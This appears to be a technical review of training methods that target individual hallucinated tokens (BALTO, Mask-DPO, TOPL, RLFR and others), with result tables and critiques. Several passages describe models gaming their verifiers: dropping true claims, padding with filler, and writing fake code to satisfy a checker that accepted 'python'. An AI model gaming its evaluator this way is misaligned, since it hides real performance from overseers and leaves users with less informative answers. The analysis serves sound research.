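BALTO may still have lower variance in longer answers, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An earlier version of the proof assumed that token gradients are unrelated and concluded that the variance is proportional to $N^-+(N^-)^2/N^+$. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with 28 wrong and 400 right, that is about 30, compared with 1,000 for GRPO. But this calculation treats the weights as independent of the tokens, whereas a token gets −1 because it is false. If they were independent, the average update would be zero and the policy would not learn.

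The measurements are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. During training on RAGTruth, a benchmark of several document-based tasks, BALTO's gradients averaged 0.020 in size, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the response-level methods. Weights of 0 and 0.1 would produce small gradients in any case, and small gradients aren't necessarily less noisy.

According to the second theorem, GRPO's penalty for a rare flawed answer grows without limit as the policy approaches perfection, while BALTO's advantages stay between −1 and 1. In practice, groups of eight answers limit GRPO's penalty to about 2.6. BALTO's bound fails whenever an answer has more wrong tokens than right ones. With 30 wrong and 10 right, each right token gets a credit of 3, so training reinforces right tokens most strongly in the worst answers. Given the pilot study, such answers are probably uncommon on FinLLM-Eval.

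### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on ConFiQA, RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, using separate questions for training and testing. Faithfulness is the share of answers in which the verifier finds no unsupported claim. Informativeness is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question, so the untrained models count as fully informative. The Q-Score is the product of the two. Each cell below gives faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score in percent.

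| Model and training | ConFiQA | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-8B* | | | |
| None | 68.2 / – / 68.2 | 34.6 / – / 34.6 | 40.4 / – / 40.4 |
| GRPO, clean or not | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 |
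| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 |
| *Qwen3-4B* | | | |
| None | 80.3 / – / 80.3 | 57.1 / – / 57.1 | 62.2 / – / 62.2 |
| GRPO, clean or not | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 |
| BALTO | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 |

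The table omits FSPO for Qwen3-4B because an earlier version of the paper printed the same twelve FSPO results for both models, evidently by mistake.

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in every column. On FinLLM-Eval, it raises Qwen3-8B's faithfulness from 34.6% to 92.5%, but 42.1% of the trained model's answers contain fewer claims than the untrained model's. Training lowers Qwen3-4B's Q-Score, the researchers' own combined measure, on two of the three benchmarks, RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval.

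Much of the improvement also does not require token-level credit. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO achieves about 90% of BALTO's gain in faithfulness on ConFiQA and RAGTruth, and nearly all of it on FinLLM-Eval, when its reward is the share of correct claims. The Qwen percentages on FinLLM-Eval all fit a test set of 133 questions. If that is its size, BALTO's 92.5% and GRPO's 91.7% differ by one clean answer, 123 against 122. BALTO's lead is clearer on RAGTruth with the larger model, and on FinLLM-Eval with the smaller one.

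Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. BALTO raised its faithfulness from 39.6% to 96.7% on RAGTruth and from 41.9% to 76.3% on FinLLM-Eval. BALTO's Q-Score on FinLLM-Eval was 48.4, barely above the 47.3 of both FSPO and GRPO with the share reward.

### How to read the Q-Score

An informativeness of 57.9% means that 42.1% of the answers had fewer claims than the untrained model's, not that they lost 42.1% of their information. On average, they may not have lost any. If the untrained model answered every question a second time, and the two answers never had the same number of claims, the second would have more about half the time, so its informativeness would be about 50%. If 16% of the pairs were tied, it would be about 58%, because ties count toward the score.

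The untrained model doesn't have this problem because its informativeness is 100% by definition, which inflates its Q-Score relative to the trained models. If a second answer from the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 58% on FinLLM-Eval, the Q-Score would be 33, below BALTO's 37.3, and the apparent decline would become a small improvement. But Qwen3-4B's informativeness of 42.1% after BALTO is lower than one would expect from an unchanged model, so its answers probably did become less detailed.

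The claim counts include every claim, whether or not it is true or relevant. If the model's answer before training has 18 true claims and 2 false ones, a new answer that deletes only the false ones fails the test because it has 18 claims instead of 20, while one that replaces them with two trivial true claims passes. Losing one claim also counts as the same failure as losing nineteen.

Multiplying the two averages also does not give the share of answers that are both faithful and sufficiently detailed. For BALTO with Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, that share could be between 50.4% and 57.9%. For FSPO, which is much less faithful but more informative, it could be between 41.4% and 59.4%. The published averages therefore do not establish which method produced more such answers.

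Average claim counts would be easier to interpret. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) published them in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, though they used the same comparison with the untrained model as a training reward. They trained with GRPO, giving each whole answer a reward that averages a faithfulness term and an informativeness term. The faithfulness term falls exponentially with the number of wrong claims, up to a limit. The informativeness term is 1 if the answer has at least as many claims as the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise.

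| Qwen3-8B training | Public financial set, faithfulness / claims | Company's own set, faithfulness / claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 / 13.4 | 90.2 / 10.8 |
| Faithfulness term only | 89.0 / 12.0 | 91.9 / 11.2 |
| Both terms | 89.5 / 13.5 | 93.3 / 12.3 |

Training for faithfulness alone reduced the number of claims per answer by about one and a half on the public set but did not reduce it on the other. Adding the informativeness term restored the lost claims without lowering faithfulness. The trained model still left out some details, however. Of the errors that Yin and colleagues found after training, 55% were missing dates that the documents had supplied, and such omissions can leave the claim count unchanged.

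### The balancing credit

Li and colleagues tested the credit for right tokens by removing it or replacing it with a fixed value. The second column shows the total credit in the example with 40 right tokens and a total penalty of 4. The other columns show faithfulness and informativeness for Qwen3-8B.

| Credit per right token | Total credit in the example | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
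| 0 | 0 | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| $N^-/N^+$ | 4 | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
| 1 | 40 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |

Using penalties without credit made answers less faithful and less detailed on all three benchmarks. On FinLLM-Eval, faithfulness was 78.2% with penalties alone, compared with 91.7% for ordinary GRPO with the share reward, which applies to the whole response.

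On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, large fixed credits raised informativeness well above BALTO's but lowered faithfulness far below it, as one would expect from rewarding every true token. In the example, a credit of 1 gives correct tokens ten times the total weight of the errors, so most of the update reinforces what the policy already writes. Li and colleagues regard the two fixed values as an adaptation of RLFH, but RLFH uses different verdict values and a separate informativeness reward, so this is not a test of RLFH itself.

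The experiment shows that the credit matters, but not that it has to balance the penalties exactly. At the error rates in the pilot study, $N^-/N^+$ would usually be well below 0.3, so both fixed values give far too much credit by BALTO's standard. Testing a fixed credit of 0.05 or 0.1 would show whether the policy needs a balance within each answer or just a small reward for true text.

### One verifier for training and testing

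Qwen3.5-35B-A3B supplied the training labels and, with the same prompt, also scored faithfulness and counted claims at test time. A trained policy could therefore raise its score by learning what this verifier accepts. The GRPO and FSPO models were trained on the same verifier's verdicts, so the comparison among the trained models is fair in this respect, but the comparison with the untrained model is not.

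In a human check of 90 samples, 81.3% of the claims the verifier had flagged as wrong really were wrong, and the other 18.7% were false alarms. On RAGTruth, 59.6% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's answers contained at least one flagged claim. If the verifier's precision was the same there, a hundred answers would have included at least 11 claims flagged by mistake. After BALTO, fewer than two answers in a hundred contained any flagged claim. In that case, training must have removed most of the true claims that this verifier rejects along with the false ones, either by rewording them or by leaving them out.

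This may also help explain how a small model overtook much stronger ones on RAGTruth, since the stronger models had not trained on the verifier's judgments. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 98.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 88.8%. On FinLLM-Eval, Claude scored 96.8% and DeepSeek 94.4%, both higher than Qwen's 92.5%.

ConFiQA's accuracy score provides evidence that does not depend on this verifier. It rises when more answers follow the supplied document and falls when more give the original fact. For Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 70.6 to 80.2, which deleting claims could hardly explain. The smaller Qwen3-4B made far fewer unsupported claims, with faithfulness rising from 80.3% to 99.0%, but its accuracy score rose only from 36.8 to 38.6.

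MT-RAG, another benchmark with documents, compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. BALTO raised precision, the share of the model's words that match, from 35.0% to 40.8%. It also raised recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model used, from 44.7% to 47.4%. GRPO with the share reward raised precision to 39.2% but lowered recall slightly, to 44.4%. Shortening alone can raise precision but not recall, so BALTO's answers must have gained some relevant wording. This is the best evidence that the method does more than delete content, though overlapping words are a crude measure of correctness.

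Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 choose the better of two answers. With Qwen3-8B, the other reinforcement learning methods won between 34.2% and 46.6% of comparisons with BALTO on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a win for neither side, so a rate just below 50% does not prove that it preferred BALTO. With Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, it chose GRPO with the share reward over BALTO in 57.7% of comparisons. Li and colleagues did not have it compare answers from the trained and untrained models, which would have been the most direct way to check whether training made the answers less useful.

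### Wrong labels during training

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the faithful tokens as hallucinated. This did more harm than labelling hallucinated tokens as faithful.

Mislabelling 20% of the right tokens produces far more errors than the verifier's 18.7% of false alarms, which is a share of only the fragments it flags. In the example with 4 wrong and 40 right tokens, the 20% adds 8 false penalties, so only 4 of the 12 penalised tokens are really wrong. At the verifier's precision of 81.3%, the same 4 wrong tokens would come with about 0.9 false penalties, or about 2% of the right tokens, if the wrongly flagged fragments are of typical length. By this measure, the experiment adds nearly nine times as many false penalties as would be expected from the error rate found in the human check.

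The same calculation may explain why false penalties did more harm. Right tokens are ten times as common in the example, so 20% of them is eight tokens, while 20% of the wrong ones is less than one. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found the reverse with rewards for whole answers. When models learned arithmetic from rewards based on their own majority answers, wrongly rewarding errors did more damage than wrongly penalising correct answers, even when total noise was the same. Removing all the false penalties helped less than removing some of the false rewards.

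BALTO's balance rule also makes random labelling errors easier to tolerate. If 8 of the 40 right tokens are mislabelled, 12 tokens are labelled wrong and 32 right, and the credit per token rises from 0.1 to 0.375. The 8 mislabelled tokens receive a total penalty of 8 and the other 32 right tokens receive a total credit of 12, so the 40 right tokens still have a net credit of 4, as they would with perfect labels. If the mislabelled tokens are random, the average direction of the update is unchanged. However, the updates become noisier because the sum of the squared weights rises from 4.4 to 16.5.

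Real verifiers' errors are not random. If a verifier regularly rejects percentages that the policy calculated from two figures in a document, those tokens get −1 nearly every time, and credits on other tokens do not correct this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly with rewards for whole answers, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. It also notes that most error rates are measured on a fixed set of outputs, although outputs change during training. BALTO's human check has the same limitation if its samples come from only one stage of training.

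*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) demonstrated the difference by building errors into an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid the format and then recovered. When it accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", learning stopped at a mediocre level. When the accepted word was "python", the models began to write imitation code with arbitrary results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

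When a verifier keeps rejecting a correct sum, a model can write it in another format. But when it keeps rejecting a true financial detail, the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to omit the detail, so an error that is harmless in arithmetic may do harm in factual writing. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematical reasoning also became shorter as the share of wrong labels increased. On the competition problems of AIME, 10% wrong labels cut the average solution by 76 tokens. Random mislabelling in BALTO could show whether noise shortens answers in general, but not whether a policy learns to avoid the true claims that its verifier rejects or to repeat the false ones that it accepts.

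## Preference and classification training on marked errors

FSPO, FARCA and BALTO sample new answers throughout training, and a verifier has to check each one. It takes less work to collect a set of texts once, mark their errors and train on the marked text. Mask-DPO uses the marks to choose which sentences of a preference pair affect the policy. TOPL trains a model to recognise false tokens and then uses the same model to generate text.

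### How ordinary DPO reinforces false sentences

DPO trains on whole answers, so it raises the probability of any false sentences in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of any true sentences in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves both kinds of sentence out of the loss.

They first sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ANAH-v2, a model that finds hallucinations, then labelled every sentence. The answer with the largest share of hallucination-free sentences became the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share became the rejected one. Let $a_i$ be 1 if ANAH-v2 finds a hallucination in sentence $s_i$ and 0 otherwise. Mask-DPO sums over the true sentences of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the false sentences of the rejected answer $y_l$:

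$$M_w=\sum_{i\in y_w:\,a_i=0}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},\qquad M_l=\sum_{j\in y_l:\,a_j=1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_w-\beta M_l)\big]$$

In the answer "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921," the first sentence is true and the second is false, so the answer could be the best of 32 from a weak model or the worst of 32 from a strong one. The table shows the weight with which the first training step raises or lowers each sentence's log-probability, assuming $\beta=0.1$.

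| Sentence | DPO, answer preferred | DPO, answer rejected | Mask-DPO, answer preferred | Mask-DPO, answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She grew up in Warsaw (true) | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| She won the prize in 1921 (false) | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

DPO always raises or lowers the probability of both sentences together. Mask-DPO never raises the probability of the false sentence or lowers that of the true one. The wrong updates in ordinary DPO partly cancel over many pairs, as they do in GRPO over many answers.

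The mask covers whole sentences, so the penalty for the wrong year, 1921, also falls on the true statement that Curie won the chemistry prize. Like BALTO's penalties on entire claims, this penalty can teach the policy to leave the sentence out.

Masking also favours filler. ANAH-v2 has a separate label for sentences without facts, and Gu and colleagues count these as hallucination-free. If both answers in a pair end with "I hope this helps!", ordinary DPO raises the sentence's probability in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one, while Mask-DPO only raises it.

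### Fewer errors and fewer facts after Mask-DPO

Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions from the ANAH collection and tested on 177 others, about topics absent from training. They also tested the policy on 183 biographies, a task outside its training data. ANAH-v2 counts sentences over the whole test set, while FActScore counts facts per answer.

| Test and evaluator | Correct | Incorrect | Score |
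|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH questions, ANAH-v2 | 461 → 548 | 476 → 161 | 49.2% → 77.5% |
| ANAH questions, FActScore | 5.95 → 5.90 | 21.29 → 18.59 | 19.4% → 25.6% |
| Biographies, FActScore | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 30.3% → 39.4% |

The 28-point gain in the first row was measured with ANAH-v2, the annotator that also labelled the training data. On the same questions, FActScore rose by only six points. After training, the number of correct sentences rose by 87 under ANAH-v2, but the number of supported facts under FActScore did not rise, so the additional sentences may contain few facts or none. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking but consider it limited because both scores rose.

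After training, the policy's biographies contained 28% fewer supported facts and 52% fewer unsupported ones. Supported facts made up 35% of all facts before training but only about 22% of the net loss. The policy therefore sensibly omitted more of its less reliable material, but these counts provide no evidence that it corrected errors.

In one published example, training removed two correct details from the model's answer. Before training, the model explained that a hei-tiki is a Māori pendant made of greenstone and traditionally worn by women, both of which the reference text confirms. After training, it instead called the pendant "distinctive and iconic", stated that its exact purpose "is not well-documented", and added headings, a summary and a closing wish that the answer would help. Gu and colleagues report that the trained model's text is more predictable to GPT-2 and take this as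 a sign that quality did not suffer, but stock phrases would also make the text more predictable.

Masking was responsible for about a third of Mask-DPO's gain on the ANAH questions. Ordinary DPO with the same data reached 68.4% under ANAH-v2 and 23.4% under FActScore, roughly two thirds of the way from the untrained model to Mask-DPO on both measures. Gu and colleagues did not run this comparison on biographies.

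How the answers were produced affected the results more than the mask did. In one variant, the policy wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in the prompt and the rejected ones without it. The preferred answers should have been more accurate, but training on them lowered the ANAH-v2 score to 39.4%, ten points below the untrained model. The number of correct sentences rose to 877 and the number of incorrect ones to 1,347. The policy probably learned to write as much as it would with a document, but without the document's facts.

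Gu and colleagues argue that Mask-DPO changes the model's knowledge as well as its preferences among answers. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one with the best ANAH-v2 score. The untrained model reached 81.0% this way and the trained one 94.1%, so choosing among many answers did not close the gap. But a short answer made of safe or empty sentences can score 100% without any new knowledge. The improvement on unseen topics is also ambiguous. Training could not have taught the model facts about topics it never covered, so it may have improved the model's use of existing knowledge or made its answers more cautious on every topic.

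Amatya and colleagues did not rerun Mask-DPO, but they tested FactAlign, which also trains on sentence labels. They found that the released FactAlign model improved on the model it started from, but the version they retrained without part of the original data did not.

### Human corrections in RLHF-V

A human correction supplies the right wording, whereas a mask only hides or penalises a false sentence. For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators rewrite the wrong segments in about 1,400 responses to questions about images. Responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one, so the two differed in little besides the errors. The DPO loss gave each token in a corrected segment five times the weight of an unchanged token. In a human evaluation of 146 responses, the share with at least one hallucination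 was 74.7% before training and 65.1% after fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about images. Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs reduced it to 57.5%. With the extra weight it was 55.5%, a difference of about three responses. Most of the benefit of targeting the errors therefore seems to have come from how the annotators built the pairs, not from the change in the loss. On another benchmark, GPT-4's rating of informativeness rose from 33.4 to 40.0, so the model did not become more accurate simply by describing less.

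### Training a detector and keeping its adapters

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to detect errors can also improve its own answers. The researchers started with image captions, some written by people and others written by a language model from human answers about the images. A language model then inserted errors, such as a wrong colour or count, and the changed tokens were labelled false. The researchers replaced the output layer of a vision-language model with a small classification head that predicts whether each token is right. They trained the head together with low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's fixed original weights. After training, they restored the original output layer and kept the adapters at reduced strength. At a quarter of full strength, accuracy on counting questions rose from 55.0% to 67.5% for Llama 3.2 11B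 Vision and from 69.2% to 71.7% for the smaller PaliGemma. At full strength, PaliGemma's accuracy fell to 12.5%, so learning to classify can also ruin a model's ability to answer. At quarter strength, the share of hallucinated tokens in PaliGemma's captions fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, but the researchers measured this with the TLDR detector itself.

### TOPL and its corrupted summaries

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to text alone. Its method, Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL), is off-policy because the policy does not generate the training text.

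The text comes from FAVA, a dataset that Mishra, Asai and colleagues built to train a model that finds and corrects hallucinations (*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, 2024). They had ChatGPT rewrite about 30,000 Wikipedia passages in other genres, such as blog articles or tweets, and added 5,000 question-answer pairs. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then inserted errors one at a time, about three per rewritten passage. Wrong names and dates, wrong relations, contradictory sentences, invented things, subjective opinions and unverifiable details appear in nearly equal proportions. In real answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2, by contrast, wrong names, dates and similar details made up almost half of the errors.

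TOPL treats the Wikipedia passage as a document and the corrupted rewrite as its summary. A token gets the label $z_k=0$ if it belongs to an inserted error and 1 otherwise. If the document gives the year as 1911 and the summary reads "In 1921 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the tokens of "1921" get 0 and the others get 1. About 33% of the training tokens are false, roughly twelve times the share Li and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B's financial answers.

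The model reads the document and the summary. A classification head $h$ turns the hidden state $H_k$, the list of numbers that represents the text up to token $k$, into a probability $p_k$ that the token is right. Training minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

$$p_k=\sigma\big(h(H_k)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[z_k\log p_k+(1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\Big]$$

Training updates only the head and the low-rank adapters, which cover the early and middle layers, such as the first 30 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Huang and colleagues then discard the head, merge the adapters into the model and generate text through the original upper layers and output layer.

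### How learning to classify could change what a model writes

During generation, a model predicts token $k+1$ from the hidden state at token $k$. TOPL trains the state at the same position to indicate whether token $k$ agrees with the document. To classify "1921" as false, the model must compare it with the year in the document, so training may make the document's content more prominent in the hidden states. The upper layers would then have more of that content to use in predicting the next token.

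This effect is indirect because the head classifies "1921" after the model has processed it, and no part of the loss raises the probability of "1911" after "In". Fu and colleagues attribute TLDR's improvement to the loss making the model more likely to generate good tokens, but the loss does not include the probability of generating any token.

Huang and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation based on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its hidden states. For a hidden state $u$, a layer with weights $W$ and an adapter of rank $r$ computes

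$$u'=Wu+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{r}v_i\,(c_i^{\top}u).$$

The product $c_i^{\top}u$ measures how strongly the state points in the direction $c_i$, and the adapter adds the direction $v_i$ multiplied by this value. The researchers used $r=4$. They describe the $c_i$ as detecting whether the text is faithful, and the $v_i$ as moving the state towards or away from faithful writing.

They tested the detecting half by measuring how well the values $c_i^{\top}u$ separate true tokens from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TOPL averaged 0.75, while supervised fine-tuning on correct summaries and DPO both averaged 0.63. A model trained to classify tokens should do better on this measure even if its writing doesn't improve. To test the steering half, they took the average difference between true and false tokens, passed it through the directions $v_i$ and added varying amounts of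 the result to the hidden states. Negative amounts made summaries less faithful, while positive amounts made them more faithful up to a point and then less.

This shows that the adapters contain a direction that affects faithfulness. Adapters trained with DPO, or with a single label for each summary, also contained one, but those methods produced less faithful summaries. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute TOPL's advantage to better detection of when to steer, though they do not claim to have shown this.

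### The test on 11 datasets

Huang and colleagues tested the method on up to 300 documents from each of 11 summarisation datasets not used in training. They measured faithfulness with another model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which scored how well the document supports each sentence of a summary. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
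|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| TLDR, adapters in all layers | 85.3 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| Lowering the probability of false tokens | 83.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Token-level variant of DPO | 80.6 | 85.4 | 78.9 |
| One label per summary | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |

TOPL has the best average over the three models, but it is only 1.2 points ahead of TLDR, which has the same objective but also adapts the final layers. On Gemma, the gap of 0.7 points is no larger than the variation between runs. On Llama, directly lowering the probability of false tokens worked slightly better than TOPL. On held-out FAVA summaries, Gemma scored 81.2 with TOPL, 83.7 with supervised fine-tuning and 84.8 with DPO, so for Gemma, TOPL's advantage appeared only on unfamiliar data.

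The sequence-level control in the last row also trains a classifier with adapters, but it uses one label for each whole summary, 0 if corrupted and 1 if original. TOPL beat it by 2.4 to 4.8 points. For Qwen and Gemma, the control's adapters also covered more layers, which could explain some of the gap. For Llama, the adapters covered the same layers in both methods, and the gap was largest. This is good evidence that local labels help, although labeling every token also gives the model many more training signals than labeling each summary once.

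TOPL also scored highest in a translation test, in which Qwen3-8B learned from human judgments of individual words in four language pairs. It scored 93.0 on new texts, compared with 92.3 for TLDR and 91.9 for supervised fine-tuning. Leaving out difficult content usually makes a translation worse, so avoidance is less likely to explain TOPL's lead here than in summarisation.

### Whether the summaries became shorter

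Huang and colleagues counted sentences to check whether TOPL's summaries were more faithful because they were shorter. On Qwen and Llama, TOPL's summaries often had fewer sentences than those from supervised fine-tuning. On Gemma, they had slightly more (4.6 against 4.5) and still scored higher. TOPL's summaries also had more sentences than those from the untrained Qwen and Gemma models, so simple shortening cannot explain the improvement for these two models. For Gemma, the average rose by about a third, from 3.5 sentences to 4.6.

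The number of sentences in a summary does not measure how much of the document it conveys, and padding with easy sentences would raise the average sentence score. The researchers also used MiniCheck to score whole summaries, where an easy sentence does not offset a false one as directly. TOPL again scored highest of the methods they compared on all three models. The whole-summary score also does not fall when a summary omits the main point.

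### Random labels

A further control kept the texts and randomly relabeled about half of the tokens "right" and the other half "wrong". Random labels substantially lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma, but Qwen3-8B still wrote more faithful summaries than it did before training.

For Qwen, then, at least part of TOPL's gain over the untrained model does not come from the labels marking which tokens are false. Training on many documents paired with summaries, or any disturbance of the middle layers, might be enough to change how it summarises. Only the difference between training with real and with random labels can be attributed to the labels. For Llama and Gemma, training on the same texts with random labels did not help, which suggests that the real labels caused the gain. But random labels can also damage a model, so comparing against them may exaggerate the value of real ones. A cautious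 estimate of that value, for any model, is its score with real labels minus the higher of its untrained and random-label scores.

In other controls with Qwen, performance changed only slightly when the share of true tokens varied between about one third and two thirds. Training on true tokens alone worked noticeably worse than training on a balanced set of similar size, as one would expect, since a classifier trained only on true tokens can succeed by always predicting "right".

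Huang and colleagues connect the Qwen result to earlier findings that Qwen models improve even under meaningless rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe the best-known case, in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo 2 gained little or got worse. They list three competing explanations. Clipping in the training algorithm may amplify the model's existing behaviors, the model may have seen the test problems before, or wrong rewards may harm stronger models less. Clipping cannot explain the TOPL result, because TOPL does not use it.

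Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the starting model itself affects the results. They trained two versions of OLMo 2, taken from slightly different points in its original training, on the same answers to arithmetic problems with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With another set of answers, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Because runs vary this much, a single run with random labels can be misleading in either direction.

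The same control would be useful for the reinforcement learning methods, several of which were tested mainly on Qwen models. In BALTO's noise experiment, Li and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the faithful tokens, which left most of the information in the labels intact, so the experiment cannot show how much Qwen3-8B would have improved with uninformative labels.

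## Rewards read from a model's own activations

TOPL discards its classifier once training ends. Other researchers keep such a classifier as an activation probe and use its scores to flag errors as the model writes or to reward the model. Probes add almost no computation, but they must first be trained on a verifier's labels, so they can learn its mistakes.

### How token probes get their labels

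Obeso and colleagues label entities, such as names, dates and citations, where they appear in an answer, so they don't have to match reworded claims to tokens. To collect long answers with many entities, they expanded an existing set of 2,280 questions roughly tenfold to create LongFact++. It includes questions about famous people, court cases and scientific references, and each prompt asks for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marks the entities in each answer and labels each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. As VeriScore does, the researchers merge the last two labels, and they treat both as hallucinations.

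A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In another test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At these rates, an answer with 20 false entities and 80 true ones would get about 16 correct flags and 13 false alarms.

The simplest probe takes the hidden state $h_i$ of token $i$ from one of the model's last layers and computes

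$$p_i=\sigma(w^{\top}h_i+b),\qquad p_s=\max_{i\in s}p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false entity and $p_s$ is the score of the whole entity $s$. Early in training, the loss pushes up the scores of all tokens in a false entity. Later it considers only the highest-scoring token, so the probe can concentrate on the wrong digits of a date.

On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, which is the probability that it scores a random false entity above a random true one. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, reached 0.71. Training low-rank adapters along with the probe raised its AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold that flagged 10% of true entities, the adapter version found 72% of the false ones. Obeso and colleagues also observed anecdotally that some adapters made models admit uncertainty more often.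 This fits the results of TLDR and TOPL, in which learning to detect errors also changed what a model wrote.

The researchers also used the probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's score passed a threshold and replace the answer with "I don't know". The remaining answers on SimpleQA were more accurate, but flagging alone can prevent errors only by removing text, and meaningfully reducing errors also removed about half of the correct answers.

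### RLFR rewards the correction

RLFR (Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards), introduced in February 2026, trains the policy to repair flagged claims by rewarding good repairs. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* explains that the probes read activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, Gemma 3 12B, during training. One round of training has five steps.

1. The policy writes a long answer to a LongFact++ question.
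2. The frozen copy reads the answer, and a probe on its activations locates each claim.
3. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false and flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
4. The policy sees the flagged claim in context and decides to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short continuation of the answer that carries out the decision. Each flagged claim gets 32 attempts.
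5. The frozen copy reads the attempts. One probe scores corrections and another scores retractions, and these scores determine the rewards.

If the policy wrote that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921, a correction might read, "Actually, let me check that. She won it in 1911." A retraction might read, "The year is uncertain, so the reader should check it."

RLFR applies the reward only to the tokens of this continuation, so it does not directly lower the probability of "1921" in the original sentence, whereas BALTO would. The continuations averaged about 180 tokens, in training sequences of about 3,500. Every token of a continuation gets the same advantage, as in GRPO, so the method is local only in that each reward concerns a single claim.

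To train the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract about 5 million claims from 77,000 answers by the untrained Gemma model and check each claim twice by web search. Gemini found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and on the rest the two checks disagreed or lacked evidence. Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim. It tried to correct 48%, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged only 15% of the corrections successful, so Gemma supplied acceptable replacements for about 7% of the unsupported claims. Of the retractions, 69% withdrew the part that was wrong.

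### Why the policy first learned to retract

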